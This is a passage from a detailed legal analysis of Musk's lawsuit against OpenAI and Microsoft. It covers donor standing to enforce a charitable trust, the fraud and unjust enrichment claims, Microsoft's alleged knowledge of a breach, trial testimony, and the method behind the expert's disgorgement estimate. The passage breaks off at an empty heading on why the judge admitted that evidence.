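Musk claimed that California's law on how charities ask for money also gave him a right to sue. OpenAI said the law covered only appeals to the public, and that Musk had been a member of the nonprofit until he left the board. Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on this in January. On 30 April, during the trial, the two sides were still filing briefs on whether OpenAI had "solicited" Musk's donations, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

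### Donations through intermediaries

OpenAI also argued that Musk could not sue over donations to OpenAI because he had not made them. He had paid YC.org and the donor-advised funds, which then paid OpenAI. A donor to a donor-advised fund gets an immediate tax deduction in return for giving up control, and the fund's sponsor has no legal duty to follow the donor's advice. OpenAI said Musk had accepted these terms and could not enforce conditions on money that was no longer his.

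OpenAI's main authority was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, which the federal appeals court for California and other western states decided in 2022. Philip Pinkert had put money in a donor-advised fund and sued its sponsor for charging excessive fees. The court held that he lacked standing under Article III of the Constitution, which requires anyone suing in federal court to have suffered an injury of their own. Pinkert could still advise on investments and grants to charities. He never had a right to advise on the money that paid the fees, so the fees had not deprived him of anything he was entitled to.

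In the January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers gave three reasons why *Pinkert* did not defeat Musk's claim:

- Pinkert sued the fund over its own fees, while Musk sued the charity that ultimately received the money for breaking the terms he said he had set.
- Musk's claim arose from the right to recommend grants, which he had kept and had used to direct money to OpenAI.
- The trial judge in *Pinkert* had distinguished the UCLA decision on the ground that the UCLA donor had restricted its gift and Pinkert had not.

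OpenAI thought the first difference made Musk's position weaker than Pinkert's, because Musk was one step further from the money. It said that no court had let a donor to such a fund sue a charity that the fund later supported. It added that if a trust existed, the settlors were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, which had owned the money when they gave it. Gonzalez Rogers responded in a footnote that Musk was the settlor because he had created the trust.

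Musk's payments into the funds had to be unconditional, and OpenAI said there was no evidence that the funds attached any conditions when they passed the money on. Any conditions must therefore have come from a separate understanding between Musk and OpenAI, but the judge did not explain how such an understanding could create a trust over money that belonged to someone else.

The judge's practical reasons were stronger. Neither side had identified an occasion when an intermediary failed to send Musk's money to OpenAI as he directed. She also warned that a ruling for OpenAI would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". A fund sponsor that knows nothing about a donor's correspondence with a charity is unlikely to sue over it. If the donor cannot sue either, only the attorney general would probably be left to enforce the trust.

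### A specific purpose or general support

OpenAI argued that there was no trust to enforce, because under the Third Restatement a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one. It said the only restrictions Musk's lawyers had identified were commitments already made in its founding papers and other public documents. Every gift to a charity is subject to the charity's stated purposes, so OpenAI argued that if those commitments were enough to create a trust, every donor would be a settlor. OpenAI also pointed out that its tax returns and audited accounts had reported no restricted donations, and that Musk had access to them and did not object.

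OpenAI argued that the attorney general, not each donor, enforces a charity's general duty to use its assets for its stated purposes. It did not claim that it could use the money however it liked, and it cited a 1953 decision in which the California Supreme Court treated all the assets of a charitable corporation as held for its stated purposes.

Musk testified that he had attached two terms to his donations, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor's terms can create a trust even if they match what the charity already does. She pointed out that a gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, even though research hospitals do such work anyway.

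The hospital example fits Musk's open-source term better than his nonprofit term. A gift for research limits what the hospital may spend it on, but a requirement to remain a nonprofit does not specify what the charity must spend the money on. Open source is more clearly a restriction, because OpenAI's founding papers promised it only with qualifications. If Musk obtained a firmer promise, he had something that other donors did not.

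Even if the jury had believed Musk about the terms, it would have had to decide what they meant. OpenAI could say that it had remained a nonprofit because the nonprofit still existed in 2026 and formally controlled the business. Musk answered that the nonprofit had kept its legal form but had moved nearly all its technology and staff elsewhere. The judge did not have to choose between these readings in January.

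The judge was less receptive to some of Musk's other arguments. His lawyers suggested that the rule about general-purpose gifts applied to members of the public but not to a charity's founders, an argument she called "novel, and unsupported". At the hearing, they also repeatedly cited the wrong comment in the Restatement.

### From "toss-up" to trial

In her March 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's conversion. Ten months later she applied a different test, so she could send the same claim to trial without changing her mind.

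| Ruling | What Musk needed | Result for the charitable trust claim |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction, March 2025 | A likelihood that he would win | A toss-up, so no injunction |
| Motions to dismiss, May 2025 | Allegations that would plausibly amount to a wrong if true | The claim went ahead |
| Summary judgment, January 2026 | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to believe him | The claim went to trial |

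The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, stressed that in May the judge only had to decide whether the claims were plausible. The January test was harder because Musk needed evidence, but a judge leaves a question to the jury if it could be decided either way.

The emails the judge listed in March show why she hesitated. In June 2015 Altman described his plans to Musk, including a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied "Agree on all." In March 2016 he answered Brockman's account of OpenAI's altruistic aims with "Sounds good." The next month he wrote that they had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. These messages show that the founders shared an aim, but Musk did not write in any of them that his money depended on it. He did not say that clearly until September 2017, when he had already given most of the money.

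By January 2026 the judge had more material than she had the previous March, but the main evidence she cited for the two terms of Musk's gifts was his own testimony.

Commentators disagreed about what the toss-up referred to. Lovely thought it meant that Musk's standing was uncertain. The post *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* challenged experts' readings of the passage, based on the order's wording. That wording supports the challenge, since the judge wrote in a footnote that Musk's standing as a settlor was sufficient for that motion. But the question of standing is hard to separate from whether a trust existed, because Musk could be a settlor only if he had created one. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford avoided this problem in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). He read the judge as thinking that there "might well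 be a charitable trust" but wanting more evidence.

### Fraud and the promises of 2017

To prove fraud in California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant made a statement they knew was false and meant the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must also show that they reasonably relied on the statement and were harmed as a result.

California law treats a promise as a statement about the speaker's present intentions, so a promise can be a lie even though it concerns the future. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the state's supreme court explained that anyone who promises to do something implies that they intend to do it. A builder who takes a deposit for a house he never means to build lies about his intentions when he takes the money, but if he means to build it and later goes bankrupt, he has broken a promise without committing fraud.

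OpenAI argued that Altman and Brockman had not promised anything. It said Altman's "enthusiastic" email of September 2017 and Zilis's report of what Brockman would like to do expressed only how the two men felt at the time. It cited a 1996 decision in which a federal judge in the same district found a statement that someone was "committed" to a company too vague to support a fraud claim.

Gonzalez Rogers replied that the statements concerned a potential fact, whether OpenAI would keep its nonprofit structure, and that a jury could take Brockman's notes as a sign that he meant to deceive. She did not directly answer the point about feelings. A jury might reasonably have read Altman's words as a promise, since he was replying to a demand for a "firm commitment", but it might also have noticed that he avoided the word "commitment".

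OpenAI's second argument was that Musk could not have relied on statements he did not believe. He had testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was being "swindled", and he had already stopped his quarterly payments. Musk countered that Altman and Brockman had reassured him *after* he raised his doubts. He testified that he agreed to go on funding OpenAI once he understood that "the fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued".

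Although Musk was suspicious, the judge wrote in her January ruling that his testimony did not conclusively show he knew at that moment that he could not rely on what the others told him. People often ask for reassurance because they are suspicious, and they may accept the answer. Musk's later payments were evidence that he had accepted it. A jury normally decides whether doing so was reasonable, unless the undisputed facts leave only one possible answer.

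The judge's reasoning let the fraud claim go to trial but did not make it a large one. OpenAI had objected that Musk gave most of the money before anyone made these statements. She replied that the timing affected how much he could recover and whether he had sued in time, but not whether anyone had made a false statement. Most of what Musk gave after the statements was office rent.

Musk's suspicions could also hurt his case, because the more clearly he had seen a fraud coming in 2017, the harder it was to explain why he waited until 2024 to sue. The judge left that question to the jury as well.

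### Constructive fraud and unjust enrichment

Constructive fraud requires a relationship of trust in which one side owes special duties to the other, and a breach of those duties by an act, a failure to act or concealment. The plaintiff must also have relied on the defendant and been harmed, but need not prove that the defendant meant to deceive. Musk said the charitable trust created such a relationship. OpenAI argued that if he could not sue over the trust, this claim failed too. Gonzalez Rogers agreed that the two claims were linked, but she had already let the trust claim proceed, so she dealt with constructive fraud in a few lines.

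California courts generally treat unjust enrichment as a "quasi-contract", in which the court requires one party to return a benefit as though the parties had agreed to it. OpenAI argued that a plaintiff who sues for fraud may not also claim unjust enrichment for the same conduct. The judge found that the two claims had different foundations, because the fraud claim concerned what Altman and Brockman had told Musk, while the unjust enrichment claim concerned an implied agreement that OpenAI had allegedly broken.

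Musk had given up his claim for breach of an implied contract three months earlier. But the judge treated the alleged agreement as the basis for his unjust enrichment claim, so a jury could still hear much of the same story. She noted that his lawyers had confirmed this basis at the hearing.

OpenAI also said that Musk had never expected payment for what he gave, and that a donor who expects a substantial benefit in return generally cannot call the payment charitable. The judge answered that an expectation of payment matters when someone seeks the value of services, as an unpaid contractor might, but Musk was complaining about money he had given on certain terms. A recent California appeals court decision supported OpenAI's position. It rejected a similar claim by a man who had donated his work to a university on condition that it keep its campus permanently. But that decision was unpublished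 and concerned services, and the judge did not mention it.

### The case for and against letting donors sue

Musk's first lawsuit, in state court, made a broader complaint. Brakman Reiser (2024), in *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit*, described the alleged wrong as the use of OpenAI's assets, including Musk's donations, for private rather than charitable purposes. Traditionally, the attorney general brings complaints about a charity's assets as a whole. The January ruling gave Musk a narrower right to enforce the terms of his own gifts.

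Some lawyers had doubted that Musk's donations gave him grounds to sue. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting. She compared Musk to a parent who cannot control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. In 2024 Calderón Gómez, an expert quoted by Fortune, thought Musk would do better to present himself as a cofounder who had signed a binding document than as a donor. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers let him proceed as a donor because a gift can create a trust even without a contract.

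Scholarship on charity law gave OpenAI some support. Its motion quoted Iris Goodwin, who wrote in 2005 that nearly all modern American authorities denied donors standing to enforce restricted gifts unless the donors had expressly kept a right to the money's return. Her account was accurate at the time, but it predates the Third Restatement's rule by seven years. OpenAI also quoted Evelyn Brody, who wrote in 2007 that the Third Restatement covers restricted gifts to charitable corporations but not gifts for their general purposes. On her reading, a donor like Musk could still have standing if he can prove a restriction.

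The best argument for letting donors sue is that public officials cannot watch every charity, and a large donor has the knowledge and money to bring a case. Musk obtained previously nonpublic internal documents and testimony about OpenAI's transfer of technology and staff. Donors may also give more if they know they can hold a charity to its promises.

However, a donor's lawsuit can affect a charity long before the donor proves anything. According to Meyer, Michael Dorff of UCLA called the March 2025 order "a big win" for Musk even though he had lost the motion. The prospect of a trial made it harder for OpenAI to convert, partly because its directors risked personal liability if a court later found the conversion illegal. A donor who also owns a competitor, as Musk did, may benefit from the delay even if his claim is weak. An attorney general has no such interest, which is one reason the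 traditional rule left these decisions to the state.

The January ruling does not bind California's courts or other federal judges, but lawyers can cite it. If other judges follow it, people whose money reached a charity through donor-advised funds could sue it over terms that appear only in old emails. Charities could protect themselves by asking large donors to confirm in writing whether a gift carries conditions, and donors who care about conditions would have reason to write them down.

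The jury's verdict was about timing, so nobody tested the judge's reasoning against a finding of fact. In *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, Philanthropy Roundtable, which campaigns for donors, regretted that the verdict left donors' rights unresolved. The group also hoped to learn whether a contract among a charity's founders could bind the charity. The trial was unlikely to settle that directly, because Musk's contract claims were no longer part of the case. The group has introduced a model bill in several states that would give donors the right to sue over broken gift agreements. Such a law would help donors with written agreements more than someone in Musk's position.

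## The claim that Microsoft knowingly helped

Musk never gave Microsoft money or received any promise from it. To win against the company, he had to prove that OpenAI had wronged him and that Microsoft knew this when it supplied the money and computing power OpenAI needed to grow. In the January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two other claims against Microsoft but sent this one to the jury.

### What Microsoft put in and what it could take out

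Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI began while Musk was still co-chair. In 2016, Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing in exchange for recognition as a sponsor. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the arrangement was commercial and that the company expected publicity from it, according to Quartz (2026). A Microsoft presentation from that August described OpenAI as a nonprofit and listed Musk as a founder, so the company knew early on that OpenAI was a nonprofit.

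The large investments came after Musk left, and they went into OpenAI's for-profit arm. Gonzalez Rogers listed the terms in the January ruling.

| Date | Investment | Maximum return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |

The first deal capped Microsoft's return at 20 times its investment, compared with the maximum of 100 times that OpenAI had announced four months earlier. The caps on its three investments initially totaled $92 billion, on $13 billion invested. Four annual increases would have raised the cap on the 2023 investment alone to about $124 billion. Microsoft invested another $750 million in late 2024, and the October 2025 restructuring replaced its capped returns with a stake of roughly 27%.

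Microsoft also signed a development agreement in 2019 with both the nonprofit and the for-profit partnership. Microsoft would build a supercomputer to train their models and be their only cloud provider. In return, it got the exclusive right to commercialize one model for a year, and OpenAI could not open-source the model during that year. Amendments in 2021 and 2023 added computing capacity and widened Microsoft's commercial rights. The two companies did not make Microsoft's license non-exclusive, or let OpenAI offer its products through any cloud provider, until a deal they announced on the opening day of the trial.

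Microsoft had its own reasons for wanting the partnership. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve the first investment. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results, according to a memo described by GeekWire, a technology news site.

### Knowledge and assistance

Musk sued Microsoft for aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty, a duty to act in someone else's interest. He said OpenAI owed him this duty because his gifts had created a charitable trust. Under California law, he had to show that Microsoft knew OpenAI was breaching its duty and gave OpenAI substantial assistance or encouragement in doing so.

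In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court required "actual knowledge of the specific primary wrong". Suspicion is not enough, but a jury may infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence. Suppose a trustee sells land that the trust deed forbids him to sell. A buyer who merely finds the low price suspicious does not have actual knowledge of the breach. But if the buyer's files contain a copy of the deed with that restriction underlined, a jury may conclude that he knew, even if he denies it.

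Microsoft sought summary judgment only on the question of knowledge. It also argued that it could not have intended to assist a breach it did not know about, but the judge found that the law does not separately require intent. Microsoft's money and computing had obviously helped OpenAI build a business, but it was harder to establish whether Microsoft knew that OpenAI was breaching a duty by doing so.

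### Scott's email, the 2020 notes and the 2022 plan

In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI training hardware and services. Scott responded, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather machine-learning talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

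This was Musk's best document against Microsoft, because Scott anticipated almost exactly the complaint Musk would make six years later. But Scott was asking a question 16 months before Microsoft invested, and he was guessing what the donors wanted. He mentioned no conditions on their gifts.

Scott told the jury that he had been asking whether OpenAI could pursue the plan at all, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman. Later in 2018, over dinner with Altman, he learned that Hoffman was investing in the for-profit and joining the nonprofit's board. That would have settled his doubt about Hoffman, but it did not show what Musk had agreed to.

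Another of Scott's answers was less convincing. According to GeekWire, he said that when he wrote the email, he did not know whether OpenAI released its technology as open source. Musk's lawyer showed him an earlier email in which Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed that he had received it. He had also called OpenAI an "open effort".

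The second document contains notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020, a few weeks after Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. In the notes, someone did not want "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" something, which Gonzalez Rogers presumed was OpenAI. Nadella commented that they needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

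The notes are good evidence that Microsoft's leaders knew Musk was unhappy before they committed $12 billion of its $13 billion investment. They are much weaker evidence that anyone thought he had a legal right to object, and they cannot show what Microsoft knew when it made the 2019 investment. They also created a problem for Musk, because if his public comments were enough to alert Microsoft to a breach, he could not easily argue that he had not yet noticed it himself.

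In February 2022 Altman shared a plan to restructure OpenAI. One aim was to end the nonprofit's formal control of the business, which would reduce what the plan called "private benefit risk". The term comes from tax law, which bars a charity from operating for private interests. Microsoft therefore knew, 11 months before its largest investment, that OpenAI had legal concerns about combining a charity with a growing business. But a plan to reduce a legal risk is not an admission of a breach, and the nonprofit still formally controlled the business when Microsoft invested in 2023.

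### What OpenAI told Microsoft

In the 2019 and 2021 agreements, the OpenAI nonprofit and the OpenAI partnership both assured Microsoft that they had the authority to sign and that signing would not breach any obligation to a third party. OpenAI gave a similar written assurance in 2023. Its 2016 application for tax exemption did not disclose any agreement with Musk. Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged that there might be no testimony that anyone had told Microsoft about a duty to Musk.

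OpenAI's word is poor evidence that it owed Musk nothing, since he accused it of breaking its promises, but it is better evidence of what Microsoft believed. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company's normal checks had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk". Scott said he did not know whether Microsoft's lawyers had checked for compliance with nonprofit law, so the checks may have missed something a specialist would have looked for.

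Even a thorough search of OpenAI's contracts might not have uncovered Musk's alleged conditions, because nobody had drawn up a gift agreement. This weakened Wetter's testimony as evidence that the conditions did not exist, but it also made Musk's argument that Microsoft must have known about them harder to support.

### Why one claim survived and two did not

Gonzalez Rogers found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had more than a vague suspicion. Besides the three documents, she cited evidence that Microsoft executives knew about OpenAI's nonprofit mission and Musk's role as a major donor. She thought Microsoft's contracts and the lack of direct testimony contradicted Musk's account but didn't cancel out his evidence, so a jury had to weigh both.

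Her reasoning depended on a broad description of the alleged wrong as a breach of duties to "OpenAI's donors, including Musk". Evidence that Microsoft knew about the mission and the donors fits that description. But *Casey* requires knowledge of the specific wrong, and Musk's complaint was that OpenAI had broken two terms attached to his own gifts. Nobody at Microsoft mentions those terms in the passages she quoted.

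Musk could answer that his terms matched OpenAI's public mission, so anyone who knew the mission also knew his terms. But Microsoft would also have had to know that OpenAI owed a donor a legal duty to follow them, and whether OpenAI owed that duty was one of the main disputes between it and Musk. The evidence was probably enough to get the claim to trial, but Musk would have had difficulty persuading a jury with it.

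The judge first dismissed the claim of interference with a contract. It depended on the implied contract claim against OpenAI, which Musk had already given up, and his lawyers conceded at the January hearing that the interference claim therefore had to be dismissed.

She also dismissed the unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because Musk had no evidence that Microsoft received any benefit directly from him. He gave money to OpenAI, and Microsoft later profited from its own investment in OpenAI. His lawyers conceded that this claim relied on the same evidence as the aiding claim and sought the same relief.

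Losing the second claim probably did Musk little harm, because California law allows a court to take away profits from someone who aids a breach. In *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), a state appeals court applied that remedy to investors who had bought stock in a company whose founders had violated their duties to the plaintiff. The investors had to give up the resulting increase in their assets.

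Microsoft argued before trial that Musk's damages expert should have separated the gains caused by its own misconduct from those caused by OpenAI's. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk did not have to isolate the effect of Microsoft's help, because someone who aids a wrong is liable for the wrong itself. Musk said that all of Microsoft's investments had harmed him, and she left the jury to decide which, if any, had. The dates could have mattered a great deal, because Scott's email was the only one of the three main documents written before the first investment.

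### Microsoft's executives at trial

Nadella testified on 11 May. Microsoft's lawyer Jay Jurata asked him about the partnership's announcement in 2019, the exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020 and the $10 billion investment in 2023. GeekWire reported that Nadella said each time that Musk had not contacted him to object, and added that they had each other's phone numbers.

The testimony helped Microsoft because it suggested that Musk had never told its chief executive, Nadella, about any conditions. But it did not show that Microsoft was unaware of his objections, since Nadella had discussed Musk's view of "closed openai" in 2020. Jurata told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that the two things he would remember best about the trial were this testimony and Musk's 2020 post about Microsoft capturing OpenAI, which Microsoft used to argue that Musk had sued too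 late.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo focused on what Microsoft had gained. He produced a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the board that its $13 billion investment in OpenAI could return $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called this a target, but the figure is the sum of the three contractual limits, so it may have been the most Microsoft could receive at that stage rather than what it expected. Nadella replied that the return could just as easily have been zero.

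Molo also showed the jury an April 2022 email in which Nadella worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had been Microsoft's early partner in personal computers, and Microsoft later overtook it. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams. The email suggests that he was more worried about depending on OpenAI than about what OpenAI owed its donors.

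Nadella had called OpenAI's nonprofit one of the largest in the world, but under cross-examination he said he was not aware of any full-time employees there before March 2026, or of any grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. This was his most useful concession for Musk. It supported Musk's complaint that OpenAI had emptied the nonprofit of its work, though it did not establish what Nadella had known when Microsoft invested.

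Musk's lawyers also tried to show that Microsoft had controlled OpenAI. Molo quoted Nadella's remark in a podcast interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella said he had been talking about technology and reassuring people that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI collapsed. In November 2023, after the board briefly fired Altman, Nadella had also objected to two potential OpenAI directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said OpenAI's insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

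Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the capital in the for-profit and effectively had the right to approve major transactions, though he said Microsoft had never refused one. The funding and approval right were stronger evidence of influence than the podcast remark and could have helped Musk prove substantial assistance, but they did little to prove that Microsoft knew about his conditions.

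Microsoft's lawyers otherwise tried to keep their client out of the founders' dispute. Russell Cohen, who led its trial team, told The American Lawyer that the only relevant questions for Microsoft were whether it had been involved in the dispute and whether anyone had told it. In his closing argument, Cohen said Scott's email showed only that Microsoft "took time to get answers to those questions" before investing, GeekWire reported. But the answer Scott described to the jury was about Hoffman.

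### How the claim ended

The claim against Microsoft failed on 18 May, when the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Reports differ on whether the jurors made a separate decision about Microsoft. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they found for Microsoft on the same grounds. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), the jurors did not need to decide the claim against Microsoft, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it orally along with the others.

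Law360's version fits better with the Daily Journal's own statement that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form. Local News Matters likewise explained that the claim against Microsoft could not survive without the charitable trust claim. Whichever account is right, the jury did not decide whether Microsoft knew of a breach.

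## How Musk's side reached $79 billion to $134 billion

In a notice filed on 16 January 2026, Musk asked for $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft if he won. The total, $78.80 billion to $134.49 billion, was roughly 2,100 to 3,500 times the $38 million he had given. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* pointed out that he named no sum for Altman or Brockman, although both were defendants.

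### Gains instead of losses

Musk could not have reached a figure like this by asking for compensation, because he had lost at most what he gave and had never held OpenAI shares whose gains he could claim. His lawyers asked for disgorgement instead. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), they argued that ordinary damages would not make up for the "distinct harm" he suffered from the unauthorized use of his contributions.

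In the notice, Musk's side compared him to an early investor in a startup, who may make gains "many orders of magnitude greater" than the original investment (The American Bazaar, 2026). But an early investor earns that return by buying shares that may become worthless. OpenAI and Microsoft replied in a motion filed the same day that "donors to a nonprofit do not expect a financial return", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

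That reply does not fully answer the demand, because a court can order disgorgement even if the victim never expected to make money. But Musk still had to show how much of OpenAI's value came from the misuse of his gifts, and the investor comparison did not help him do that.

Musk's request for the defendants' gains also raised the question of whether a judge or a jury would set the amount. In federal court, juries generally decide claims for legal remedies such as damages, while judges decide claims for equitable ones such as injunctions. Musk's lawyers said his version of disgorgement was a legal remedy because he sought money for a benefit the defendants had received from him. OpenAI did not accept that a jury had to decide the claim.

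Musk's first federal complaint, in August 2024, sought much broader relief. HackerNoon's *Musk Wants It All* (2024) lists compensatory damages, restitution, an accounting of the defendants' gains and a ruling on whether OpenAI's license to Microsoft was valid. Musk also wanted a constructive trust, an order treating any assets traceable to his money as held for someone else's benefit. In January 2026 he gave a dollar figure only for disgorgement, though he reserved the right to seek punitive damages and an injunction.

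### The three steps

The estimate came from C. Paul Wazzan, an economist at the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group. The firm's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) describes him as a litigation specialist who had given nearly 100 depositions and testified at more than a dozen trials.

Wazzan started with the value of OpenAI's for-profit company, which investors had recently put at $500 billion. The nonprofit owned 26.2% of the company, a stake worth $131 billion. Wazzan credited Musk with 50% to 75% of the nonprofit's value. Half of $131 billion is $65.5 billion, the bottom of his range for OpenAI.

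The top of the range uses a larger base as well as a higher percentage. Three quarters of the original $131 billion base is $98.25 billion, about $11 billion less than Musk asked for.

| | OpenAI, low | OpenAI, high | Microsoft, low | Microsoft, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount Musk sought | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Share credited to Musk | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
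| Implied base | $131.0 billion | $145.9 billion | $26.6 billion | $33.4 billion |

Neither the defendants' reply brief on Wazzan's evidence nor the judge's order admitting it explains the larger base for OpenAI. That base would match a stake of about 29% in a $500 billion company, or a 26.2% stake in one worth about $557 billion. Wazzan may have added an amount for the warrant that entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the price rises far enough, but this is a guess.

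He applied both percentages to Microsoft's gains from investing in OpenAI. If $26.6 billion and $33.4 billion are 26.2% of those gains, he must have estimated the gains at about $102 billion and $128 billion. Both estimates are below $135 billion, the two companies' valuation of Microsoft's stake in October 2025. He may have deducted some of what Microsoft had paid, since disgorgement covers only net profit.

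In his deposition, Wazzan said that the nonprofit had received all of the OpenAI gains he calculated. He had not calculated wrongful profits for Altman, Brockman or any other OpenAI defendant. He agreed that if Musk won, some of the nonprofit's economic interest would transfer to Musk. Musk was therefore asking for between half and three quarters of the stake held by the charity he said he was defending. Eleven months earlier, he and other investors had offered $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets.

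### Four reasons to credit Musk with half or more

At a $500 billion valuation, each percentage point of the nonprofit's stake credited to Musk was worth about $1.3 billion, more than 30 times everything he had given. The valuation and the size of the stake were on record, but Wazzan had to estimate Musk's share himself, and he considered four factors.

Wazzan looked at Musk's share of the donations OpenAI received before Musk left its board in 2018. He treated this money as "seed funding" that mattered more to OpenAI's success than later gifts. The cutoff makes a large difference to Musk's share. In November 2017 Musk complained that he had provided 70% of the cash, but his $38 million is about 29% of the $133 million OpenAI had received by 2021.

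OpenAI and Microsoft objected in *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) that Musk's expert cited no study or other evidence for valuing the early money more highly, though it is reasonable to think that a new organization needs its first donations most. When their lawyers asked at what point OpenAI had become established enough for donations to matter less, he answered that it was "sort of a continuum".

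In 2017, while negotiating a for-profit, the founders discussed a draft share table under which Musk would have held 51.20%. His lawyers said the table showed how the co-founders valued his contributions, because Brockman and Sutskever had proposed it. The defendants replied that there was no evidence Altman had agreed, and that the founders never settled on a division of shares.

They also objected, more persuasively, that the 51.20% depended on Musk investing $100 million in the new company and becoming much more involved in it, and that he did neither. The $100 million was more than two and a half times what he eventually gave OpenAI, and it would have bought him shares. Musk answered that the other three were also supposed to invest. But they were to receive smaller stakes partly because they would invest less, which suggests that the table was mainly a plan for dividing a company according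 to future investment. It is weak evidence of who had created the nonprofit's value by 2017, and weaker evidence of who had created it by 2025.

**Musk's stake in xAI.** Wazzan observed that Musk "tends to own a large share" of companies he helps found and finance. He listed Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest, in xAI, for his estimate. Musk's lawyers said that an AI startup was a better comparison than an electric-car maker. The defendants noted that Wazzan had not given this reason himself. He also did not know how much money Musk had put into xAI or whether Musk had an executive role there.

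Musk's stake in xAI is the weakest of the four factors. A founder's stake depends on how much he invests, what he negotiates and how many shares he later sells. The xAI stake could at most suggest what Musk might have demanded from a for-profit OpenAI in 2015, but the founders set OpenAI up as a charity.

Wazzan credited Musk with contributions other than money, including help recruiting important staff such as Sutskever and the researcher Durk Kingma. This factor is probably the strongest, because OpenAI's early value lay largely in the people it could attract. But Wazzan had not tried to measure what either man contributed, and he did not consider whether anyone else had helped to recruit them. He said he did not know who Kingma was, and he could not say whether Sutskever's work or Musk's recruitment of him was worth more to OpenAI.

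### From four factors to a percentage

The defendants' most damaging criticism concerned how Wazzan turned these four factors into a range of 50% to 75%. He gave no formula or weights. When the defendants asked how much of the range came from Musk's donations and how much from his other contributions, he replied, "All of it is attributed to all of it." He said he would need a different analysis to separate the two. He also conceded that "you wouldn't find" his third step, crediting part of the value to Musk, in a textbook.

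Without the weights, nobody could check the result. Another economist could have used the same four factors to arrive at 20% or 90%, and Wazzan's reports would not have shown which figure was wrong.

He had also written that it was "necessary" to compare Musk's contributions with those of others, but he assigned a percentage only to Musk. He had not valued the other donors' money, the work of Altman, Brockman or Sutskever, or the staff's work before 2019. "The other guys would reside in the piece that's left over," he testified, and he could not name all of them. His estimate left between a quarter and a half of the nonprofit's value to everyone else who built it, although Musk had left the board almost five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

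Musk's lawyers answered that the four factors were distinct but "mutually reinforcing". They also complained that the defendants' experts had offered no way to quantify contributions other than money. That may show how hard the task was, but Musk still had to prove that his expert's method was reliable.

### Particular wrongs and double counting

A second group of objections concerned Wazzan's failure to divide his total among Musk's claims or gifts. If a jury had decided that OpenAI misused only the 2017 gifts, it would have had no figure for them, although Wazzan thought some gifts were worth more than others.

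He also treated the full value of the defendants' stakes as a result of the alleged wrongdoing, without trying to separate out gains that had other causes. But OpenAI's value in 2025 also reflected years of research, billions of dollars of Microsoft's computing and the success of OpenAI's products. Some of that value might have existed even if OpenAI had kept every promise Musk said it made.

The defendants also accused Wazzan of double counting. Musk had described the result of the three steps as the portion of all the wrongful gains that came from his contributions, so the defendants argued that adding any sum from Microsoft would count some of those gains twice. This is not obviously right, because the nonprofit's shares and Microsoft's shares are separate property. Their stronger objection was that Wazzan never justified applying the nonprofit's 26.2% to Microsoft's gains. If those gains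 belonged to the charity, it is unclear why only about a quarter of them should have gone back to it.

### Why the judge admitted the evidence

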